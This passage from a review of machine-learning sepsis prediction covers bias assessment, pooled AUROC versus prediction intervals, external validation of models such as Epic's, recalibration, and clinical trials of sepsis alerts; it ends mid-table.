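Moons and colleagues define risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in estimates of a model's performance. These estimates may be too high or too low, so a high risk of bias makes them unreliable but does not prove that the model is poor. They treat applicability separately. A study of intensive care in Boston might be free of bias but have little relevance to a ward in rural India.

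PROBAST+AI, published in March 2025, replaces the 2019 version of the tool and assesses a model's development (16 questions) separately from its testing (18 questions). The separation is useful because a carefully built model can be poorly tested, and vice versa. The update also addresses problems that the older version did not cover well, such as faulty methods for handling rare outcomes and unfairness to particular groups of patients. Its glossary defines data leakage, in which information from development enters the test and usually inflates measured performance, for example when one of a patient's two hospital stays is used for development and the other for testing.

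*Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction* applies the usual PROBAST rule, under which a study's overall risk of bias is high if any of the four domains is high, low if all four are low, and unclear otherwise. Recent sepsis reviews have used more lenient scales. Singla and colleagues rated only SEPRES as high and their other seven studies as "moderate", a category the rule does not include. Lee and colleagues used an adapted version of PROBAST+AI with more columns and rated 7 of 34 studies as high and the other 27 as "some concerns". Yet 18 of the 34 have a "high" in at least one of the columns on bias and would be at high risk overall if the usual rule were applied to those columns.

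The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. Lee and colleagues marked validation as a high concern for a model that its developers tested on data from 461 American hospitals, but as a low concern for several models that had only internal validation. Readers should check the reasons behind a rating before relying on it.

Reviewers can only assess what developers report. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) therefore published the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline on what to report about a prediction model, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) adds a way to score how fully a paper complies. A complete report can still describe a biased study, but it lets readers see the bias. For sepsis, the most common omission seems to be calibration. Abbas and colleagues and Singla and colleagues both found that developers seldom report it, and in Lee and colleagues' table, 23 of 34 studies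 have no entry for calibration or alarm thresholds.

### Why a pooled AUROC misleads

Moor, Abbas, Singla and their colleagues all judged the studies too different to pool, although the title of Abbas and colleagues' review mentions a meta-analysis. Lee and colleagues pooled 34 studies and got an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the average. A hospital that wants to know what to expect from a model should use the prediction interval, which was much wider, at 0.660 to 0.983.

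The two intervals differ because only one of them includes the variation between studies. Lee and colleagues worked with the logarithm of AUROC / (1 − AUROC), which is 2.35 for the pooled value. On that scale, the intervals are approximately

Confidence interval = 2.35 ± 2.03 × SE

Prediction interval = 2.35 ± 2.03 × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, about 0.14, and τ² is the variance between studies, 0.665. The confidence interval extends 0.29 on each side of the average, and the prediction interval extends 1.68. Further studies would shrink SE but would not change τ² much. Even with an unlimited number of studies like these, the prediction interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.98. A model at the bottom of that range ranks patients about as well as the Charité network did in Berlin, and one at the top ranks them almost perfectly.

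Nearly all of the variation between the studies (99.98%) reflects real differences in patients, labels and test design rather than chance. Such differences can distort pooled averages. Within a single study, sepsis is usually harder to predict further ahead, as it was for xAI-EWS. Yet studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a pooled AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.894 for those with shorter horizons. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the reversal may be chance, but the long-horizon studies may also have had easier patients or easier comparisons. Lee and colleagues warn against reading the difference as an advantage for either horizon.

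Many of the 34 studies also used overlapping data, so they are not independent evidence. Fourteen used MIMIC, and three used the PhysioNet Challenge records, part of which come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with one study per public dataset, 22 studies remained and the pooled AUROC rose slightly to 0.923, so repeated use of the same patients doesn't explain the high average. A more likely explanation is that 25 of the 34 studies had only internal validation and that the reviewers generally took the best or main model from each. Pooling the results doesn't correct for optimistic bias that most of the studies share.

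The extracted data are less certain than figures given to three decimal places suggest. Lee and colleagues list 32 of the 34 studies as using Sepsis-3, but one of these dates from 2015, a year before that definition existed. Moor and colleagues describe three others (Kam and Kim, Scherpf, and Lauritsen) as using SIRS-based rules. Kam and Kim's AUROC is 0.99 in one review and 0.929 in the other, apparently because the reviewers chose results for different prediction horizons. One of the pooled studies, judging by its title, predicts the prognosis of elderly patients who already have sepsis.

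Lee and colleagues could not pool sensitivity and specificity, because too few studies reported them at a stated threshold. A hospital therefore cannot use the figure of 0.913 to estimate how many false alarms its staff would have to answer.

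## What happens at hospitals the model has not seen

Intensive-care models of all kinds lose about 0.04 of AUROC on average at a new hospital. The hospital also needs to know how early a model warns of sepsis there, how often it raises false alarms, and how much of the lost performance local staff can recover. A few large tests address these questions, but none covers EASP or xAI-EWS, and most concern models that American hospitals already use.

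### Four databases in three countries

*Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the widest tests in intensive care. It combined records from the MIMIC, eICU, Emory, Amsterdam and Swiss HiRID databases. The final analysis, published in 2023, leaves out Emory and covers 136,478 admissions, 25,694 of them (18.8%) with sepsis.

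The researchers reduced each record to hourly values of 59 vital signs and laboratory results, plus four fixed patient characteristics, such as age. They left out antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors so that a model could not use the start of treatment as a sign of sepsis. Their main model is a neural network that uses attention weights. They trained it on one database at a time and tested it on the others.

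In this table, the AUROCs come from the final analysis and the other figures from the 2021 preprint, which had nearly the same AUROCs.

| | Held-out patients, same database | Other databases | Other databases, after tuning on 10% of local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.761 | 0.807 |
| Positive predictive value at 80% sensitivity | 39% | 29% | – |
| Median warning before onset | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours | – |

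The headline result of the final analysis was that the network detected 80% of septic patients 3.7 hours before onset, with 1.4 false alerts for each true one. In the preprint, the 3.7 hours comes from the internal test. At new hospitals, the median warning was less than half as long, with about 2.4 false alerts for each true one.

Even a ratio of 2.4 false alerts for each true one is optimistic for many units. Moor and colleagues counted only the first alarm in each stay, so a patient without sepsis could produce at most one false alert. They also calculated the ratio for a group in which 17% of patients had sepsis. If only 5.2% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about nine false alerts for each true one. The lower figure is realistic, since another team found it in nearly the same databases after applying its own exclusions.

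The network's Shapley values also varied between databases. Blood pressure and heart rate ranked highest overall, and low blood pressure raised the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect. But the leading effects matched medical expectations better in eICU than in the Amsterdam database. Doctors' approval of the explanations at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the explanations will make medical sense at another.

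### Training on several hospitals

A hospital choosing among models trained elsewhere can't tell in advance which will suit its patients. Moor and colleagues ran the models trained on all the other databases and used the highest score at each hour. This worked at least as well as the best single model, and retraining one network on the combined data did not improve performance further.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues studied combined training in more detail in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, using 311,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and Amsterdam. Sepsis networks trained on three of these databases and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 0.787 in MIMIC and 0.711 in eICU. Networks trained and tested on the same database reached 0.816 and 0.741, about 0.03 higher in each case.

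Models trained on combined data usually performed about as well as the best model trained on a single source. This suggests that adding hospitals helps mainly by raising the chance that one of them resembles the new one. It would also explain why earlier researchers, who trained and tested models within eICU's 208 hospitals, found that performance hardly dropped between American regions. But the combined models often overestimated risk, so they were less well calibrated than locally trained models.

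Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five algorithms designed to favour relationships that hold at several hospitals. For sepsis, none improved the AUROC by more than 0.003 over ordinary training on any database, and one reduced it to between 0.56 and 0.62. Three training databases may be too few for such methods to separate general patterns from local ones.

In one of their external tests, the score overstated how well a network transferred. The network was trained on eICU and scored 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC, but a network trained on MIMIC scored 0.824 in MIMIC, which is 0.055 higher. The eICU network's score rose in MIMIC because the patients there were easier to rank.

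### Sepsis Watch in community hospitals

Duke University developed Sepsis Watch from the neural network of Futoma and colleagues. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) tested the Duke model on later patients from Duke's own hospital. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits from 2020 and 2021 to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio.

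In Valan and colleagues' evaluation, the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across four sites, higher than in any of the intensive-care transfers. This is good evidence that a model from a university hospital can work in community emergency departments, although a high AUROC is easier to achieve there because many patients are plainly not septic. The AUPRC was 0.177 to 0.252, so averaged over all levels of sensitivity there would be roughly three to five false alarms for each true one. The evaluation was not independent, because 12 of the 15 authors work at Duke.

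### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression trained on data from three unnamed health organisations, and it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all septic patients) who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert is most likely to help.

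Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to Epic's labels. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong given those definitions. Dutta and colleagues cite a study from another hospital that supports his explanation. It used diagnosis codes as labels and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

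Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the model depends on what doctors have already done. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took the highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off points. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that treatment was under way.

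| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row of the table, an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random. Staff had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85% of septic stays, so most of the model's apparent performance came from hours when staff were already worried. Of the four orders, blood cultures mattered most. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the predictions made after a culture order, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

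The AUROC of 0.47 may make the model look worse than it is. Any model has far less data to use at the time of the first order, and cutting off a septic patient's record early tends to lower the patient's peak score. But the model performed poorly even without the cut, with an AUROC of 0.62.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and gives an AUROC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model in two county emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024), and later researchers list that study among those that found poor discrimination and calibration. TechTarget describes a comparison in five hospitals in which the model missed more cases and gave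 later warnings than SIRS or SOFA, although it was more accurate at high thresholds.

### The revised Epic model

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. When the pooled figure of 0.65 appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies behind it mostly concerned first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That reply is fair, since the revised model performs better.

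*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 emergency and hospital visits at four American health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
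| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC, highest score per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, every score, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Scores above the threshold per case of sepsis in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

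The revision did better at every site than the original model, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. It also kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. The last row is discouraging, though, because even at Emory a nurse who responded to every high score would check 24 of them for each patient who became septic within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts, but the share of correct ones stayed low.

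Dutta and colleagues ran this same second version of the commercial model silently in Massachusetts, where its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the sepsis definition. Mass General Brigham trained it on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21% of all visits, and about 11% of those flagged involved sepsis.

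Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after culture or antibiotic orders. This result follows partly from their definition of onset as the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. When they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell but the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A simple loss of information would have lowered both. The cut-off probably also changed which patients were compared, so the fall in AUROC overstates how much the model relies on the lactate order.

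Both studies tested the model at hospitals that had supplied training or tuning data, so they are closer to temporal validation than external validation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, with alerts hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from the highest score in each stay, which is within the range of the tuned versions.

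When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged predictions hour by hour, looking eight hours ahead, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. This doesn't prove that local tuning raises AUROC by 0.13 or more, because they compared patients at the same hour after admission and then averaged over the hours. Like absolute onset matching, this method gives a model no credit for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. In their data, 72% of cases began within 12 hours.

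### Why performance changes

A change in the mix of patients can lower the AUROC even if the model works exactly as before. Suppose two-thirds of the patients without sepsis are emergency visitors who go home the same day. The model ranks a septic patient above such a visitor 97% of the time, but above an admitted patient only 75% of the time. The overall AUROC is an average over both kinds of pair:

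AUROC = ⅔ × 0.97 + ⅓ × 0.75 = 0.90

A model's AUROC can be lower at a hospital that uses it only on admitted patients. In the Massachusetts data, where 68% of visits ended with discharge from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.75 among patients admitted through that department. For predictions over the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

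The mix of patients can also change what a measurement means. A fever is weaker evidence of infection after an operation, and 72% of stays in Amsterdam followed surgery, compared with 19% in eICU. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other chronic illnesses were more common.

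Hospitals also differ in when they take measurements. Epic's revised model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of septic visits at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Those patients got no usable warning, and the AUROCs in the table leave them out. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that a model that relies on informative missingness will also do worse where testing protocols differ.

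Errors in coding and units are easier to fix but also easier to overlook. A normal creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, the American unit, is 88 micromoles per litre, the unit many European laboratories use. In a model built for American units, a value of 88 would indicate catastrophic kidney failure. Moor and colleagues checked for such errors by plotting the distribution of every measurement in all five databases. Other errors produce plausible values, which such plots may miss. The Massachusetts team treated a missing entry for oxygen support as room air, which is sensible if nurses record oxygen whenever a patient receives it. At a hospital that stores ventilator settings in a separate system, the same rule would classify a ventilated patient as breathing unaided.

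Sometimes the new hospital lacks the data needed to label sepsis cases. Where databases had no cultures, Moor and colleagues identified suspected infections from repeated doses of antibiotics. They compared this rule with the usual one in MIMIC, which has the data for both. Of the cases that met either rule, 69% met both. Even a model that predicted one label perfectly would therefore appear to make many mistakes when tested against the other. The same substitution makes the Boston network's drop in performance in Berlin hard to interpret.

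Hospitals also change over time. Moor and colleagues' data date from 2001 to 2016, and treatment and record-keeping have changed since. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance, but their study lasted less than six months. Once staff can see the alerts, the alerts can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a culture and antibiotics, the patient then meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, and a doubtful alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small at their four sites, because sepsis rates did not change and staff had already been getting alerts from the older version.

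No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Separating them would require changing one thing at a time, for example by using the same sepsis label at both hospitals and comparing only similar patients.

### What local adjustment can and cannot repair

The easiest adjustment is to change the alert threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold would miss far more than the intended 40%. A poorly matched threshold may also have hurt the challenge entries' performance at hospital system C. But changing the threshold does not change how the model ranks patients. In Massachusetts, no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, even one that few patients reached.

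Recalibration corrects the risks themselves. If a new hospital differs only in how common sepsis is, a simple formula will do:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (local odds of sepsis ÷ odds of sepsis in the training data)

Suppose 18.8% of the training patients had sepsis but only 5.2% of local patients do. The odds of sepsis are 0.232 in the training data and 0.055 locally, so the correction factor is 0.055/0.232, or 0.24. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.24 gives odds of 0.10, or a risk of about 9%. Without the correction, a doctor would see a risk more than three times too high.

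Where hospitals differ in other ways too, developers can fit a new curve that maps the model's scores to observed sepsis rates. Rockenschaub and colleagues used isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls as the score rises. Fitting the curve requires data from local patients with trustworthy labels. It leaves the ranking of patients essentially unchanged, so a model that can't tell septic patients from others would give everyone the average risk.

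Retraining on local data can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. In Moor and colleagues' test, tuning on 10% of local data recovered slightly more than half of the lost AUROC. That 10% averages about 3,400 admissions per database, roughly 640 of them with sepsis. A unit that admits 500 patients a year would need almost seven years to collect as many, and by then the earliest records might be out of date.

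Retraining can't supply a blood count that the laboratory has not yet run, and it will reproduce any fault in the local sepsis labels. If doctors at a hospital tend to overlook sepsis in elderly patients with no fever, those patients get no cultures, they are labelled as not having sepsis, and the retrained model learns to rate similar patients as low risk. The retrained model can also pick up local testing habits that the original had not learned. Each retrained version is in effect a new model, so the good results at MetroHealth are weak evidence about the version another hospital will run, and that version needs its own test there. Its explanations also need to be checked again, because retraining can change which measurements the model relies on.

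Another approach is to give no prediction when a patient's record looks unlike the model's training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* presents COMPOSER, a neural network that labels such patients "indeterminate", whether the mismatch comes from errors, missing values or a different population. Its developers used data from 515,720 patients from two American health systems. This approach could prevent some false alarms at a new hospital, but staff would still have to find sepsis in the indeterminate patients without the model's help, and an unusual hospital might have many of them.

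### Where tests are missing

All the tests described here took place in rich countries, most of them in the United States. Rockenschaub and colleagues used all four major open intensive-care databases available to them, and all were Western. Tests elsewhere, such as the Ruijin study in Shanghai and those of the Italian blood-count models of Campagner and colleagues (2025), involve few hospitals. These tests don't show how a model would perform in a low-income country, where staff may measure vital signs only a few times a day and have no laboratory at night. A model that needs dozens of hourly inputs might not run there.

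Results for subgroups vary between studies. Wong and colleagues found no differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with different rates of sepsis. In Massachusetts, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. But groups with similar AUROCs can still have very different alarm rates. At the single threshold that Tuttle and colleagues used, the model caught 35% of septic patients under 34 and 67% of those over 69, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the younger group and 32% of the older. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the 35% figure is uncertain. These audits also miss patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, because those patients aren't counted as cases in any group.

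Calibration gets less attention than ranking, even in the better studies. Dutta and colleagues report an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk for Sepsis-3, and they call the calibration relatively poor. The gap is larger than the average risk, because only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis.

Independent evaluation is also uneven. Outsiders have scrutinized the Epic models most, largely because so many hospitals already run them, but Epic gave Wong and colleagues its accuracy figures for the revised model in an online meeting, not in a published study. Other models depend more on their makers for evaluation. *Development and Validation of Deep-Learning-Based Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Prediction System* (Kim, Tae and colleagues, 2023), which uses Korean intensive-care data, lists 11 authors, four of whom have addresses at VUNO, a medical software company in Seoul.

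## What has been measured when models were used in patient care

A model can rank patients accurately and still not help them, for example if its alarms come after doctors have given antibiotics or if nurses are too busy to respond. To measure a benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors saw the alarms with similar patients whose doctors did not. The best-known studies in adults report fewer deaths with machine-learning alarms, but one of them randomised only 142 patients and the others did not randomise anyone. Later randomised trials have mostly found small gains in the speed of treatment and provide little evidence on survival.

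### InSight: a randomised trial with 22 deaths

Shimabukuro, Barton and Feldman (2017), in *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival*, tested InSight, a commercial model from Dascena, in two intensive-care units in San Francisco. From December 2016 to February 2017, a computer randomly assigned each new patient to monitoring by the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector, alone or together with InSight. InSight calculated a score from 0 to 100 every hour, mainly from vital signs and age. If the score passed 80, the charge nurse got a phone call and assessed the patient in the usual way.

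| | Detector only (75 patients) | Detector and InSight (67 patients) | Reported P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital stay (primary outcome) | 13.0 days | 10.3 days | 0.042 |
| Deaths in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) | 0.018 |

The P values come from one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit. Most trials use two-sided tests, which can also detect harm and would roughly double these values. The difference in hospital stay would then no longer be significant (P of about 0.08). The difference in deaths would still be barely significant, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 24 percentage points, but one more death in the InSight group would have raised the P value for deaths to about 0.07.

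Shimabukuro and colleagues also planned the trial to detect a 1.5-day reduction in hospital stay, but it was too small to do so reliably, because the standard error of the difference was about 1.5 days. In a trial this small, only an unusually large difference can reach significance, so a significant result probably exaggerates the true effect. It is hard to believe that a phone call reduced mortality by more than half. In the far larger trial of the HeRO score in newborns, the death rate fell by about a fifth.

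Patients in the InSight group got antibiotics 2.76 hours earlier on average, which is a plausible way the alarm could have helped them. However, staff knew which patients had triggered InSight and may have watched them more closely. Two Dascena employees did the statistical analysis, and the other three authors had received consulting fees or research funding from the company.

### TREWS: comparing fast and slow responses

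The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has been studied on a much larger scale. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The main analysis, by Adams and colleagues (2022), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics.

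Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment for severity and symptoms, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff dealt with alerts promptly.

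All of these patients had an alert, so the study has no comparison group without TREWS. It compares fast with slow responses, and the speed of a response depends partly on the patient. In an invented example where the alert has no effect, 1,000 patients have typical sepsis with fever and 1,000 have a confusing illness with stomach pain. Mortality is 10% in the typical group and 16% in the other, and doctors promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases but only 40% of the confusing ones.

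| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sepsis | 80 deaths among 800 | 20 deaths among 200 |
| Confusing illness | 64 deaths among 400 | 96 deaths among 600 |
| Total | 144 of 1,200 (12.0%) | 116 of 800 (14.5%) |

Prompt confirmation could appear to save 2.5 lives per 100 patients even if it saved none. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, which would remove part of such a bias. They could not adjust for how busy the ward was, or for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but did not record. Even if fast responses save lives, some doctors would have responded just as fast without an alarm.

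*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes this work as a prospective multisite trial that showed reduced mortality. That description is too strong, because patients were not assigned to either TREWS or ordinary care.

### COMPOSER and Epic: before and after

A before-and-after study has a comparison group without alarms, but those patients come from an earlier period. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* to evaluate COMPOSER, the network that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate". They introduced it in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022 and compared 1,152 septic patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the previous two years.

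Mortality among septic patients was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% after it. To estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues fitted a time-series model to the months before the launch, accounting for season, patient volume, age, severity and COVID-19. The model predicted a mortality of 11.4%, so they report a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved. Of that reduction, only 0.8 points are an observed fall, and the other 1.1 are a predicted rise that did not happen. A rise was plausible because septic patients tend to do worse in winter, but the model was fitted to fewer than two full winters, both during the pandemic.

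The alarm could also have changed who counted as septic. About 7.2 patients a day met the study's criteria before the launch and 7.9 after it. The criteria include a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts both in a mildly ill patient can add a survivor to the septic group. If all the additional patients were mildly ill survivors, mortality among the rest would have been about 10.5%, no lower than before. Average severity did not change, which is evidence against this explanation. Winter infections could also account for the increase.

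The number of alarms also casts doubt on the estimate of 22 lives saved. COMPOSER produced about 235 alarms a month, or about 1,120 during the study. In earlier tests, its positive predictive value at the chosen threshold was 20%, which would mean about 225 alarms for patients who had sepsis. If all 22 lives saved were among those patients, their mortality would have had to fall by about ten percentage points, leaving almost no deaths. The positive predictive value may have been higher in use, or the true benefit may lie near the lower end of the interval. Staff training could also have improved care for septic patients who never triggered an alarm, but that benefit would not come from the model's predictions.

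The share of patients who received the full sepsis bundle, a set of recommended early treatments and tests, was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. The share who received timely antibiotics rose less, from 82.8% to 84.6%. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered the alarm with "will notify MD immediately". That comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study, because nurses choose this answer for patients who look infected.

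*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, used a similar design to study Epic's sepsis model. It covers 86,884 hospital encounters before the model became visible to staff in August 2024 and 14,254 in the four months after. Mortality among all inpatients was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%.

That is a one-third fall in deaths from all causes, which is too large to attribute to a sepsis alarm. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Raszke, Giebel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sepsis accounts for 30–50% of hospital deaths in high-income countries, so the alarm would have had to prevent most or all sepsis deaths. Encounters per day also fell, from about 195 to 111, which suggests that the two periods did not cover the same kinds of patients.

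### Later randomised trials

Randomisation avoids these problems, but a trial needs about 13,500 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%. Most trials of sepsis alarms have been far smaller and have measured how quickly patients get treatment.

One trial tested Epic's model in a single emergency department. Staff in the intervention group saw a warning flag, and the system also notified a pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* attributes the faster treatment to the algorithm, but a pharmacist who prepares antibiotics at once could speed up treatment even if the flag is inaccurate. In a Thai hospital, researchers randomised groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert.

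Two other trials found no effect on the outcomes that matter most to patients. In four paediatric emergency departments, *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a model that identifies children at risk of septic shock. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested a system that automatically pages doctors when a patient with suspected sepsis is about to miss the three-hour deadline for the sepsis bundle, but does not predict sepsis.

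The figures for the first two trials in this table come from the 2026 review of decision support, and those for the children's trial come from the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Treatment, with and without the system | Patient outcome, with and without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic flag and pharmacist notice | 285 and 313 | Median time to antibiotics: 2.3 and 3.0 hours | Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28: 24.1 and 22.5 |
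| Thai machine-learning alert | 256 and 318 | Antibiotics within an hour: 68.4% and 60.1% | – |
| Children's shock prediction | – | Early sepsis treatment: 39.0% and 38.9% | No material effect on shock |
| Reminder pages | 670 and 707 | Full bundle delivered: 22.7% and 17.1% | Deaths: 8.4% and 8.3% |

In the Thai trial, the median time from triage to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. That four-minute difference is unlikely to affect survival, although it sounds better as a percentage. Staff were already fast, so the alert had little room to improve treatment times. It may help more in hospitals where patients wait for hours, but this trial can't show that.

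The children's trial is the clearest null result for machine learning. The adjusted odds ratio for early treatment was 1.07, and the alert did not speed up antibiotics. The result may not apply to adults, whose sepsis is more common and presents differently, but it shows that a working prediction model can leave treatment unchanged.

Researchers have also begun to use language models, which can process the free text of doctors' and nurses' notes. The San Diego group has added one to COMPOSER to review patients for whom the network's prediction is uncertain. The group's randomised trial, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), tested a language model for a different task. The model checked the records of septic patients at discharge and reported to the doctor whether the care had met the US government's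 quality measure.

The trial randomised 66 emergency doctors, who treated 301 eligible patients. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, an adjusted difference of 13.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 23.4). The largest gain was in the fluid requirement, which depends heavily on how doctors document what they gave, so part of the improvement may be better documentation. Deaths and intensive-care admissions did not differ significantly. Because doctors receive the feedback after treating a patient, it can only change how they treat later patients.

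### A large trial of a simple rule

The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the qSOFA trial that Prescott and colleagues cite, which included 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The computer generated an alert when a patient had at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours, but staff could not see the alerts until it was their ward's turn to use them.

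According to a Critical Care Reviews summary of the trial, the reported 15% reduction in deaths appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw data, 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. Adjustment changes the result mainly because wards switched to visible alerts as the pandemic grew. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alert group.

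This invented example shows how raw totals can hide a real benefit. The alert lowers mortality by 15% in both periods, but most of the patients with an alert come from the period with higher mortality.

| | Hidden alerts | Visible alerts |
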